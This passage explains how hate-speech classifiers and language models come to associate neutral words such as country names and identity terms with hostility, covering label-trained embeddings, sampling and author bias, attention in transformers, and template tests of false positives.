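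Words with two meanings have to be classified sentence by sentence. *PejorativITy* (2024) covers 24 Italian words whose main meaning is harmless but which are also used to insult women, and pairs each with one unambiguous word for the harmless sense and another for the insult. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) used large language models to classify terms as coded or ordinary in each passage, and collected 16,550 high-confidence coded examples.

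Dictionaries are less helpful with recent changes in how words are used. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a hate-speech tool that takes its list of derogatory terms from Wiktionary, whose entries do not always reflect how far a group has reclaimed a word. The tool's builders therefore instruct its language models to be cautious when members of a group may be using such a word about themselves.

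## How training on hate labels changes neutral words

The embeddings from /pol/ and Twitter came from unlabelled posts. When researchers train a hate-speech classifier on labelled posts, they often let the training adjust the word vectors too, so the labels become a second source of hostile associations.

### "Pakistan" before and after training

Badjatiya and colleagues gave an early example in 2017. They trained three kinds of neural network to predict the labels of 16,000 tweets. Waseem and Hovy had labelled each tweet "racist", "sexist" or neither for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016), using criteria drawn from critical race theory. The simplest network, the FastText classifier (related to the fastText embeddings), averages the vectors of a tweet's words. The other two also take word order into account. All three adjusted the word vectors during training.

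They then listed the nearest neighbours of three words, including these:

| Word | In GloVe | After training on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| *pakistan* | karachi, lahore, india, taliban, punjab, islamabad | murderer, pedophile, religion, terrorism, muslim |
| *muslims* | christians, hindus, terrorists, sikhs, extremists, buddhists | prophet, quran, slavery, pedophile, terrorist, murder |
| *female* | male, woman, girl, artist, person | sexist, feminism, blonde, dumb, equality, three vulgar insults |

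Badjatiya and colleagues took these lists as a sign that the vectors had adapted to the task. They wrote that the new neighbours showed "hatred" and that the GloVe neighbours generally did not. This slightly understates the hatred in the GloVe neighbours, which already included *taliban* for *pakistan* and *terrorists* for *muslims*.

The paper doesn't specify which network produced the new lists, or whether its vectors started from GloVe or from random numbers. If they started from random numbers, *pakistan* wouldn't have been near *lahore* except by chance. The missing cities would then only mean that a network learns very little geography from 16,000 tweets, though the appearance of *murderer* would still need an explanation.

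The label-trained vectors also seemed to make detection much more accurate. In the best system, a network first learned the vectors, and a second program then classified each tweet from the average of its words' vectors. It reached an F1 score of 93.1 (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hateful posts found, and 100 is perfect). Arango, Pérez and Poblete, in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, found that the first step had mistakenly used all the tweets, including those later used as the test. When they trained the vectors only on the training tweets, F1 fell to 73.1. The second program's only input was the averaged vectors, so the vectors must have contained information about the test tweets' labels, and training on labels can evidently change word vectors a great deal.

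### The same push for every word in a post

The classifier that averages word vectors is simple enough to show how this happens. For a post of $n$ words with vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, it computes the probability that the post is hateful as

$$p=\sigma\!\left(w\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i\right)$$

where $w$ holds the classifier's weights and $\sigma$ is the same function as in word2vec. The label $y$ is 1 for a hateful post and 0 for a harmless one. Training reduces the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy:

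$$L=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

The derivative of $L$ with respect to the total inside $\sigma$ is $p-y$, and each word's vector enters that total multiplied by $w/n$. The gradient for any word in the post is therefore

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i}=\frac{(p-y)\,w}{n}$$

Training moves each vector a small step against its gradient. Take a hateful post of ten words that includes a slur and a country name, and suppose the classifier is undecided, so $p=0.5$. With a step size of 0.1, each vector moves by

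$$0.1\times\frac{(1-0.5)\,w}{10}=0.005\,w$$

The formula does not depend on which word is being updated, so the vectors for the country name, *the* and *of* move exactly as far as the vector for the slur beside them, and in the same direction.

Because training moves words only along $w$, words from different hateful posts can also become neighbours. Suppose $w$ and the vectors of two words all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If training adds $w$ to both words, their cosine rises from 0 to $1/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2)=0.5$. *Pakistan* and *murderer* could therefore have moved together without ever appearing in the same tweet. After this kind of training, closeness reflects similar labels as well as the similar surroundings it reflects in GloVe.

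Real systems differ in the details. The FastText classifier in the 2017 experiment had three labels instead of two, and its training procedure rescaled each step. In networks that use word order, the push varies from word to word. Also, $w$ changes during training, so the direction of the push isn't quite constant.

### How harmless examples cancel the push

The word *the* doesn't end up as a hate word because it also appears in harmless posts. For a harmless post, $y$ is 0, and with $p=0.5$ each of the ten words moves by $-0.005w$, so one harmless post undoes the effect of one hateful post.

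The exchange rate depends on the classifier's current estimate. If one post in ten is hateful, a classifier that knows nothing else soon learns to give every post a probability of about 0.1. A hateful post then moves its words by $0.009w$ and a harmless one by $-0.001w$, so it takes nine harmless posts to cancel one hateful one. These invented words each appear in 100 posts of ten words:

| Word | Hateful posts | Harmless posts | Total movement at first |
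|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Country name, in typical posts | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Country name, in posts chosen for hostility | 60 | 40 | 0.50 *w* |
| Slur | 95 | 5 | 0.85 *w* |

A word does not move if the proportion of hateful posts among those containing it matches the proportion in the whole dataset. The country name in the third row has 40 harmless examples but still moves more than half as far as the slur.

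Those 40 examples become more useful once the name's vector has moved. The classifier then scores harmless posts about the country too high, and training on each error pushes the vector back toward where it started. The slur keeps its high score because few harmless posts contain it. With enough examples of both kinds, the classifier can learn that the slur is a better sign of hate than the name.

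Without harmless examples of a neutral word, the classifier makes no errors that would teach it to separate the word from hate. If a name and a slur appear only together and only in hateful posts, the classifier can't tell which of them matters, and giving them equal weight fits the data perfectly. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. Their network could use context, but with too little data it had "no error signal" that would require it to.

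A rare neutral word can also appear only in hateful tweets by chance. About 35% of the tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset are racist or sexist, so if a neutral word appeared in three tweets picked at random from it, all three would be hateful about 4% of the time ($0.353^3$). In a vocabulary with thousands of rare words, this would happen to quite a few of them.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

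Dixon and colleagues counted how often identity terms appeared in the 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages on which they trained a toxicity classifier. They gave each term's frequency in toxic comments and in all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of the comments were toxic. Combining the figures gives a rough estimate of how many of the comments with each term were toxic:

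| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Estimated share of the term's comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *gay* | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| *queer* | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| *homosexual* | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| *lesbian* | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| *muslim* | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| *transgender* | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| *black* | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
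| *feminist* | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| *atheist* | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| *bisexual* | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

The skew varies widely between terms. Comments containing *feminist* or *atheist* are toxic about as often as the average comment, while those containing *gay* are toxic six times as often, and early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The estimates for the rarest terms are unreliable. *Transgender*, for example, appeared in only about 26 comments, roughly five of them toxic.

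Comment length adds to the problem. Toxic comments in the dataset tend to be short, and the gradient formula divides by $n$, so a word in a five-word insult moves ten times as far as a word in a fifty-word comment with the same error. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the network Dixon and colleagues used, but they also found that length mattered when they added harmless comments to balance the data.

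### Why "football" predicted abuse

Much of the imbalance comes from how researchers find their examples. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample of 16,000 tweets would contain only 16 to 480 abusive ones, which is very little to learn from. Waseem and Hovy instead searched for words likely to appear in abusive tweets, and collected many tweets about women in sport, especially female football commentators.

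Wiegand and colleagues calculated the PMI between each word and the "abusive" label. In a dataset drawn almost at random from Twitter, the top ten words were all insults or swear words. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, the top four were *commentator*, *comedian*, *football* and *announcer*. Wiegand's team then trained a FastText classifier on Waseem and Hovy's dataset and gave it 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so at least 325 of its 350 flags were wrong.

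These words have nothing to do with identity, which suggests that the mechanism will affect any neutral words that are common in the hateful examples. But names of groups are especially likely to be affected, because people looking for hate speech often search for the groups it targets. In another dataset that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of *Jew* were in abusive posts, although about 14% of all posts were abusive. *Hollywood* and *CBS* were among the words that best predicted abuse in that dataset, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. In a third dataset, common Arabic first names were strongly associated with abuse.

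An ordinary test won't reveal the problem, because *football* predicts abuse in the test tweets too. When Wiegand and colleagues removed 25 topic words from Waseem and Hovy's data, F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. A classifier trained on the unaltered data scored only 53 to 62 on five other datasets. Newer models have the same weakness. Yin and Zubiaga describe an experiment in which fine-tuned BERT models lost 2 to 30 points on a different dataset.

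Keyword searches don't explain all of this, because the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues compared also came from different websites. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separated the two influences by drawing both random and topic-based samples from the same collections. Averaged over abusive and harmless comments, F1 was about 81 for random samples and 75 for topic-based ones on Wikipedia comments, and 65 and 62 on comments from the platform Civil Comments. The source made a difference of 13 to 16 points and the sampling method only 3 to 7. However, these scores measure accuracy, and a dataset can be easy to classify because its neutral words predict the labels, so the result doesn't undermine the finding about *football*.

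Collecting tweets by keyword can affect word vectors even without hate labels. Kamble and Joshi (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection from Code-mixed Hindi-English Tweets Using Deep Learning Models*, trained word embeddings on 255,309 tweets they found by searching for Hindi swear words and the names of minority groups. The cosine similarity between *women* and a word for transgender people was 0.726, compared with 0.348 in general embeddings. They considered this a more accurate picture of how the groups are related in society. The higher cosine may just as well reflect the search, which selected tweets where these groups are likely to appear among insults. They gave no figures for unrelated words, so all cosines in embeddings trained on this fairly small collection may have been high.

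### One author's vocabulary

A dataset can also reflect the habits of a few people. Wiegand and colleagues found that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's data (1,915 tweets), and that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones.

The account behind the racist tweets wrote about Islam. Rizoiu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, noticed that the racist examples in a version of this dataset referred almost exclusively to Islam and its followers. Their classifier labelled as racist a harmless tweet that asked how a supposed leader of all Muslims could run and hide, because it used words such as *Caliph* and *Allah*. So *pakistan* probably moved towards *murderer* and *pedophile* in 2017 mostly because of one person's tweets, which are poor evidence of how racists in general write about Pakistan, let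 alone how Twitter users do.

Arango and colleagues tested how much classifiers relied on familiar authors by putting all of each author's tweets in either the training data or the test data. The method from the 2017 experiment found only 15% of the hateful tweets under this split. To widen the range of authors, they also built a new training set with at most 250 tweets per author in each class and added hateful tweets from another dataset. On a separate collection, the share of hateful tweets found rose from 12.5% to 64.4%, even though the new training set was half the size. But the share of flagged tweets that were hateful fell from 69.1% to 44.8%.

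### Annotators' stereotypes

People still have to label a perfectly balanced set of posts, and their opinions of a group may affect what they call hateful. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) asked 857 American adults to rate the warmth and competence of eight groups, including immigrants, Muslims and liberals. They then had the participants label 56 posts, seven about each group, on which earlier annotators had disagreed. For each extra point participants gave a group for competence on an eight-point scale, they gave 3% more hate labels to posts about that group, and their odds of disagreeing with other participants were about 25% lower. Warmth ratings had no clear effect.

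The direction is perhaps surprising, because if people overlook attacks on groups they consider incompetent, those groups' names should get *fewer* hate labels and move less towards hate.

Trained annotators showed the opposite pattern. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues analysed 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 psychology students had labelled after training. This time the researchers measured stereotypes from language, as the average cosine in GloVe between a group's name and 192 words about competence. Posts about groups with low scores more often received a majority label of "hate", and the annotators disagreed about them more. The students' training and similar backgrounds may have made them more alert to attacks on these groups. Or the posts about these groups may have been more hateful, in which case the labels were right and the annotators' stereotypes had little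 effect on them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The researchers then trained three types of classifier on the Gab posts, 100 times each. All three produced more false positives for groups with low competence scores. One classifier used weighted word counts instead of pre-trained vectors, so the labelled posts must have contributed to this pattern alongside any hostile associations from pre-training. It is harder to tell how much they contributed. For BERT, the paper reports 20.3% fewer false positives for each one-point rise in competence, but the highest competence score of any group name was 0.22, so it is unclear what a full point would mean.

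### Fixed vectors and newer datasets

One precaution is to keep the word vectors fixed during training. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Debiasing Static Embeddings for Hate Speech Detection* to keep the biases of their datasets out of the vectors. In the averaging classifier, it would stop a country name from moving, but the weights would still change. With a step size of $\eta$ and an average vector of $\bar v$ for the post, each post changes them by

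$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y-p)\,\bar v$$

If many hateful posts contain the name, $w$ turns towards the name's vector, and the name's contribution to the score rises even though its vector hasn't changed. The contribution of any other word $u$ changes by $\eta(y-p)\,\bar v\cdot u$, so the contributions of words with similar vectors rise too. Hateful posts about Pakistan could raise the score of *India*, even if no labelled post mentions India. If training also updates the vectors, more of the change can be limited to the words in the labelled posts.

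Datasets also stay in use for years. Both of those in the study by Sun and colleagues date from 2020, though they record information that Waseem and Hovy's labels did not. One has 83,077 tweets with information about the people who wrote them, about half of whom are women and about half non-white, so researchers can check whose harmless tweets a classifier flags. The other identifies the groups that offensive posts target, but very unevenly, with 38,880 annotations for Black people, 2,850 for Asian people and 660 for white people. Labels for targets also don't supply the harmless sentences about the same group that would offset the push of neutral words toward hateful ones.

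Wiegand and colleagues suggest checking any dataset by listing the words most strongly associated with the hateful label. If *football* or the name of a country is near the top, the classifier will probably learn to treat it as a sign of hate.

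## Models that give a word a new vector in each sentence

Contextual models compute a new vector for *Pakistan* in each sentence, but they start from a fixed vector and use weights learned from earlier text. A harmless sentence therefore only partly removes the influence of what people wrote about the country in that text.

### How attention changes a country name's vector

BERT, the GPT models and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a fixed vector for each one, called its input vector. It also adds information about each token's position in the text. RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, has 50,265 tokens, each with an input vector of 768 numbers, according to *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (Grindrod and Grindrod, 2025).

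The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention compares every token with the others and computes a score $s_{ij}$ for how much token $j$ matters to token $i$. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds a weighted mix of the other vectors to the token's own:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad v_i^{\text{new}}=v_i+\sum_j a_{ij}\,Wv_j$$

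The table $W$ holds learned weights that determine what information passes from one token to another. The sum includes the token itself.

Suppose one number in each vector stands for hostility, and $W$ leaves it unchanged. The number is 4 for a slur, 0.5 for *Pakistan* because of its training contexts, and 0 for all other words. When the model updates *Pakistan*, the slur gets a score of 2, *Pakistan* itself gets 1 and the other words get 0. In the six-word sentence "Send those ___ back to Pakistan", with a slur in the gap, the weights are 0.52 for the slur, 0.19 for *Pakistan* and 0.07 for each of the other words. The hostility of *Pakistan* rises to 0.5 + 0.52 × 4 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 2.7.

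| Sentence | Input vector | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We spent a week in Pakistan | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Send those ___ back to Pakistan | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Never shout ___ at Pakistan fans | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

After one layer, the abusive sentence and the one that condemns abuse have had the same effect on the name's vector. Their effects differ after the second layer because the first also changed the slur's vector. In the third row, *never* and *shout* have reduced the slur's hostility from 4 to 1, so the second layer adds less of it to the name. The travel sentence adds no hostility, but the name's initial 0.5 remains. All these figures are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters, since real models rescale the vectors between layers.

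Real models also don't represent hostility as a single number. RoBERTa has 12 layers, each with 12 sets of attention weights, and after attention each layer processes every token's vector separately. Training determines all of this at once, so whether *never* weakens a slur in a given model has to be tested.

BERT and RoBERTa use the words on both sides of a token to compute its vector, but GPT models use only the earlier ones. In GPT-2, *Pakistan* therefore has the same vector in "Pakistan is full of mountains" as in "Pakistan is full of ___", where the blank is a slur. The slur affects only its own vector and the vectors of any words after it.

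### VAST: pleasant words in unpleasant sentences

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) measured how much a sentence changes a word's associations in *VAST* (Valence-Assessing Semantics Test). They took words that people had rated for pleasantness, put each into a sentence, and extracted its vector from every layer of GPT-2. They scored each vector against pleasant and unpleasant words with the single-word form of WEAT, then correlated the scores with the human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the vectors reproduce the ratings perfectly.

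Each word appeared in four kinds of context: a random sentence from Reddit, the bare "This is ___", a sentence that matched the word's rating, and one that clashed with it. For a very pleasant word, the matching sentence was "It is very pleasant to think of ___" and the clashing one was "It is very unpleasant to think of ___".

In layer 8 of 12, the correlations for the random, bare and clashing contexts were within 0.01 of one another, which means that the vectors still mostly reflected the word itself. After that they separated. These are the results for a list of 399 words, most of them clearly pleasant or unpleasant:

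| Context | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 12, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Bare | 0.76 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Clashing | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.54 |

The low scores in layer 12 are mostly a measurement problem. Eight of a vector's 768 numbers made up more than 80% of its length in that layer, and they seem to help predict the next word rather than represent the current one. The last column gives the results after Wolfe and Caliskan removed the eight strongest directions.

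The correlation of 0.55 for clashing contexts is in some ways surprisingly high. If the sentence alone decided the vector, words would seem to have the opposite valence in these contexts, and the correlation would be negative. So GPT-2's vectors combine the sentence's valence with the word's own, and the word's own counts for more.

This suggests that when a neutral word appears beside a slur, its vector moves towards hostility in the later layers. It may move further than the vector of a pleasant word would, because a neutral word such as a country name has little valence of its own to offset the sentence's. But the experiment didn't test this. Words rated in the middle of the scale kept the template "It is neither pleasant nor unpleasant to think of" even in the clashing condition, and none of the templates contained a slur.

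The layer numbers don't apply to other models either. In RoBERTa, which is more similar to the models used in many hate-speech classifiers, the four contexts gave different results from the first layer on.

A drop in the correlation isn't necessarily an error, because people rated the words on their own. In *Mixed Feelings, Single Polarity* (Öhman and Mohammad, 2026), 29 students judged words as positive, negative, both or neither, first in isolation and later in sentences. Students changed their judgement of a word in 56.8% of cases. For four control words, whose sentences were meant to preserve the usual reading, they changed it in 19.9%.

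Students also called a word both positive and negative less often when they saw it in a sentence, in 8.9% of judgements compared with 23.2% when they saw it alone. Öhman and Mohammad chose 50 words that were sensitive to context, so the 56.8% isn't an estimate for English in general. Still, a vector that stayed the same in every sentence would be a poor model of how people read.

### Word senses, negation and quotation

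Contextual models work best on words with several meanings. A static model gives *Skype* the same vector whether it means the app or a coded insult, but a contextual model can give the two senses different vectors if the sentence makes clear which one is meant.

Negation is harder for these models. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reviews tests in which BERT and similar models tended to make the same predictions for a statement and its negation. Further training on negated sentences helped, but BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another 2019 model, still had difficulty.

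One possible reason is that the vectors contain the negation but the usual comparisons barely detect it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that, in models that match text to images, putting *not* before a phrase shifted its vector in a fairly consistent direction, by 31% of its length. If the two vectors are equally long, their cosine similarity is $1-0.31^2/2$, or about 0.95. A program that relies on cosine similarity would therefore treat "not a dog" as nearly the same as "a dog". A classifier with its own weights could learn to use the direction of *not* if negation affected the labels in its training data.

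There is less evidence about quotation. Grindrod and Grindrod suggest that the offensiveness of slurs is a good candidate for storage in the input vector, because slurs stay offensive in many kinds of sentence. A model that stored it there would start from the same vector whether a writer was using a slur or quoting it. The later layers would then have to take account of phrases such as *he shouted* or *the court heard*.

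### Associations stored in the model

Hiding a word can separate the association stored for it from what the sentence contributes. In *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field and Tsvetkov (2019) took BERT's vectors for words in 42,306 film plot summaries, once with the word visible and once with a blank in its place. They averaged each word's vectors over its occurrences and trained a program to predict human valence ratings from the averages. On words it had not been trained on, the predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.83 when the word was visible and 0.70 when it was hidden. Over many occurrences, the surrounding text therefore provides a good deal of information about a word's valence, and the visible word adds more.

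The associations BERT learned in training can be wrong for a particular text. Field and Tsvetkov applied the same idea to power instead of valence, in news articles about allegations of sexual harassment against the comedian Aziz Ansari. Annotators had judged which person in each of 383 pairs the articles portrayed as more powerful. With the names visible, predictions from BERT's vectors were right for 49.3% of pairs under the better of two scoring methods, no better than chance. With the names hidden, they were right for 59.0%. Field and Tsvetkov attribute the difference to BERT having learned who is usually powerful, while the articles described a case in which those roles were reversed. The same problem could affect a friendly post about a country that people usually write about with contempt.

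Some of what the model stores is already in the input vectors, before any attention takes place. Grindrod and Grindrod sorted RoBERTa's input vectors into 200 groups by similarity. *Pakistan* and *Syria* were in a group with *Muslim*, while *Germany*, *Spain*, *Italy*, *Russia* and *France* were in another. This grouping reflects topic and doesn't show hostility, but it places *Pakistan* closer to a religion than to the countries in the other group. A classifier that learns to associate *Muslim* with hate could therefore extend the association to *Pakistan*.

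In 27 of the groups, the words' valence ratings were distributed in a way that random groups of the same size almost never matched. Ratings of how taboo each word is showed the same result in four groups, after Grindrod and Grindrod excluded two groups with only one rated word each. One of the four centres on *sexual*, *women*, *woman*, *feminist* and *female*. It presumably stands out because it includes sexual terms, which people rate as taboo, but it also groups ordinary words for women with those terms.

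Newer and larger models also have input vectors of this kind, and changing them changes the model's answers. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline studied Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025). They used pairs of opposites, such as *kind* and *cruel*, to define 28 directions, then compared the positions of 301 words along these directions with ratings of the words by 1,750 Americans. In the Gemma models, the correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

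They then moved a word's input vector along one direction, by 35% of its length, and asked the model about a different quality. For example, they moved *winter* towards *beautiful* and asked whether the model associated it more with *kind* or *cruel*. *Kind* became more likely, although the question was the same. In the smallest Gemma model, these side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely related directions. They were smaller in the larger models but did not disappear. If training text has pushed a country's name towards *cruel*, the model may also connect it with other bad qualities that the text never linked to it.

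It is less clear which layers handle valence after that:

- *Negative Before Positive* (2026) traced negative valence to early layers and positive valence to middle and late ones.
- *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) used a different method and found positive emotions easier to read out in early layers and negative ones in late layers.
- *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that one open model, Gemma-4-E4B, represents valence early and another, Apertus-8B, builds it up through the late layers.

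These studies are about emotions rather than groups of people, but they make it unlikely that hostile associations are in the same layer in every model.

### How a group's name affects the words around it

Through attention, a name with bad associations can also affect the vectors of harmless words nearby. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) used this effect to test language models for bias. They generated sentences that describe someone by several group terms and end with the word *person*, then measured the valence of *person* in the last layer of five models. Since the sentences were otherwise identical, any difference in valence had to come from the group terms.

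Averaged over the models, the effect sizes were 0.60 for *cisgender* over *transgender*, 0.48 for *affluent* over *destitute* and 0.42 for *heterosexual* over *homosexual*. In GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-3, more than 99% of the sentences in the most unpleasant tenth contained *homosexual*.

The choice of words probably accounts for part of this last result, and a test with *gay* and *straight* might have shown a smaller difference. *Destitute* is also an unpleasant word for anyone. But the experiment does show how a harmless sentence can end up with an unpleasant vector. Attention spreads the group term's stored associations to *person*. A classifier that uses only the sentence's vector could not easily identify the source of the unpleasantness.

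### Rarely seen names

Models have fewer examples from which to learn about rare names, and they often split them into pieces. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021) examined 3,757 American first names in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*. The median white man's name appeared 28,455 times in Wikipedia, and the median Black woman's name 1,566 times. BERT had a single token for 62% of the white men's names but only 8% of the Black women's. (GPT-2 was different, with 54% for both.)

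They then put every name into the same 1,000 Reddit sentences, so that "I saw Taylor last week" became "I saw Latisha last week". In BERT, GPT-2, T5 and XLNet, the rarer a name was, the less its vector varied from sentence to sentence. The correlations between frequency and similarity across sentences ranged from −0.52 to −0.76. If names of small countries and little-known ethnic groups behave the same way, a friendly sentence will change their vectors less than it would change the vector for *India*.

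It is much less certain that those vectors are also more hostile. When Wolfe and Caliskan tested BERT with a list of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, rarer minority names scored as less pleasant, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. With a list of eight words of each kind, the correlation was −0.02. In GPT-2, it was close to zero with both lists. Because the BERT result depends so much on the word list, it is weak evidence of a general rule.

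The paper's explanation has also lost some of its support. It argued that models overfit rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts in which they appeared, partly because rare names ended up less similar to their input vectors. In an *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41* (2022), Wolfe reported a bug in the code for that measurement, and the correlations were no longer significant once it was fixed. The finding that rare names vary less across sentences does not depend on the faulty code.

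VAST reports a related weakness in GPT-2. For single-token words, the correlation with human valence ratings was 0.70 in the initial layer. For words split into several tokens, it peaked at 0.46 in layer 8, so the model needs several layers to combine their meaning. The test did not control for word frequency, so splitting may not be the only cause. Many slurs are rare or deliberately misspelled, and they probably have the same problem as rare names.

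### Offensive stereotyping in BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa

The swear-word measure for static embeddings doesn't apply directly to models that have no single vector for each word. For these models, *Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (Elsafoury, 2023) builds a test from sentences. It combines 78 identity terms with 21 pairs of words, one offensive and one nice, to make 1,638 pairs of sentences such as "You are a dumb Asian" and "You are a friendly Asian".

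For each sentence, the test hides the other words one at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives them. The score is the share of pairs in which the offensive version makes the rest of the sentence more probable, so 0.5 means no preference. The first figure in each cell is for marginalised groups and the second for the others:

| Identity terms | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa |
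|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.44 | 0.52 / 0.42 |
| Race and nationality | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.76 |
| Religion | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.60 |
| Social class | 0.56 / 0.48 | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.34 |
| Disability | 0.68 / – | 0.67 / – | 0.54 / – |

In BERT and RoBERTa, terms for marginalised races and nationalities, such as *Mexican*, *Indian* and *Arab*, were associated with the offensive words more often than terms like *Dutch* and *Canadian*. The reverse was true in ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For religion, all three models had higher scores for Christian terms than for Jewish, Muslim and other minority ones. None of the differences between marginalised and other groups was statistically significant.

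Some scores are based on very few words. The comparison group for sexual orientation and gender identity has only two terms, *heterosexual* and *cisgender*, and the published list misspells the first. Templates such as "You are a incredible Asian" and "You are a best Asian" are also ungrammatical, which makes the *a* less probable and could bias the comparison towards the offensive version for reasons unrelated to the group. Because the same templates apply to every group, differences between groups are more trustworthy than a score's distance from 0.5.

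Elsafoury reports that the scores correlate strongly with surveys of online hate and with differences in classifiers' error rates between groups. These correlations are not significant either, and each is based on only a few data points. Together, the results suggest that the models store some offensive associations, but they don't show the consistent difference between ethnic groups that appeared in the static embeddings.

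### Tests on larger and newer models

Researchers usually can't inspect the vectors of commercial models, so they test the models' answers. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had seven models associate words with personal names. Straattaal is a variety of Dutch that young people of many ethnic backgrounds speak. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (maximum bias), Qwen3-30B showed minimal bias, and larger and newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 showed the most. When the prompt named the language varieties and the ethnic groups, the larger models scored close to 1.

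The more capable models may have scored higher because a model can only reproduce a stereotype it has learned. Counting only the Straattaal words that a model could paraphrase correctly lowered the scores somewhat but did not change the pattern.

Larger commercial models don't always do worse. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, had three open and three commercial models fill in gaps in 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. The commercial models had lower bias scores throughout. Religion produced the most unbalanced choices in every model and language, ahead of race and gender. The two tests differ in task, language and models, so they give no simple answer to whether newer models have fewer hostile associations.

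*A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) comes closer to measuring valence. It built networks of word associations from people and from Mistral, Llama 3 and Claude Haiku, and measured how pleasant the words connected to each group were. *African* had more negative associations than other ethnic terms in all three models and in people. People were at least as biased as the models about ethnicity but less biased about religion.

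Text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for search or classification, have a related weakness. *What is in a name?* (2025) tested models from Google, OpenAI and others on short stories that shared either their characters' names or their plot. The models often seemed to give more weight to the names than to the plot. If country names have the same effect, a classifier built on such vectors could confuse an insult to Pakistanis with a defence of them.

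## False alarms on harmless sentences that name a group

A hostile association in a model affects users only if it changes which posts the model flags. Dixon and colleagues looked for false alarms of this kind at Jigsaw, the Google unit that developed Perspective. Their baseline classifier gave sentences such as "I am a gay man" toxicity scores that were too high, but an ordinary test showed little sign of the problem. The classifier scored a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one 96% of the time.

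### The template test

To find the errors that this average hides, they wrote short templates with a gap and filled the gap with identity terms from a list of 51:

| Label | Examples of templates |
|---|---|
| Harmless | "I am ___"; "I am a ___ person, ask me anything"; "___ people are just like everyone else" |
| Toxic | "I hate all ___"; "___ people are gross and universally terrible" |

This gave 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. Replacing *gay* with *Canadian* leaves the rest of the phrase and its label unchanged, so any difference in error rates between the two terms is due to the terms themselves.

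Dixon and colleagues set the threshold at the point where the classifier's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. They then compared the false positive rate for all the phrases (FPR) with the rate for each term $t$ and added up the gaps:

$$\sum_{t}\left|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_t\right|$$

If the overall rate is 10% and three terms have rates of 2%, 8% and 20%, the gaps are 8, 2 and 10 points, which add up to 20 points, or 0.20.

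The published sum for the baseline classifier, 74.13, probably covers all ten times the researchers trained it, because 51 gaps of at most 1 from a single run cannot add up to more than 51. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by 14.5 percentage points on average. The same calculation for missed toxic phrases gives about 7 points.

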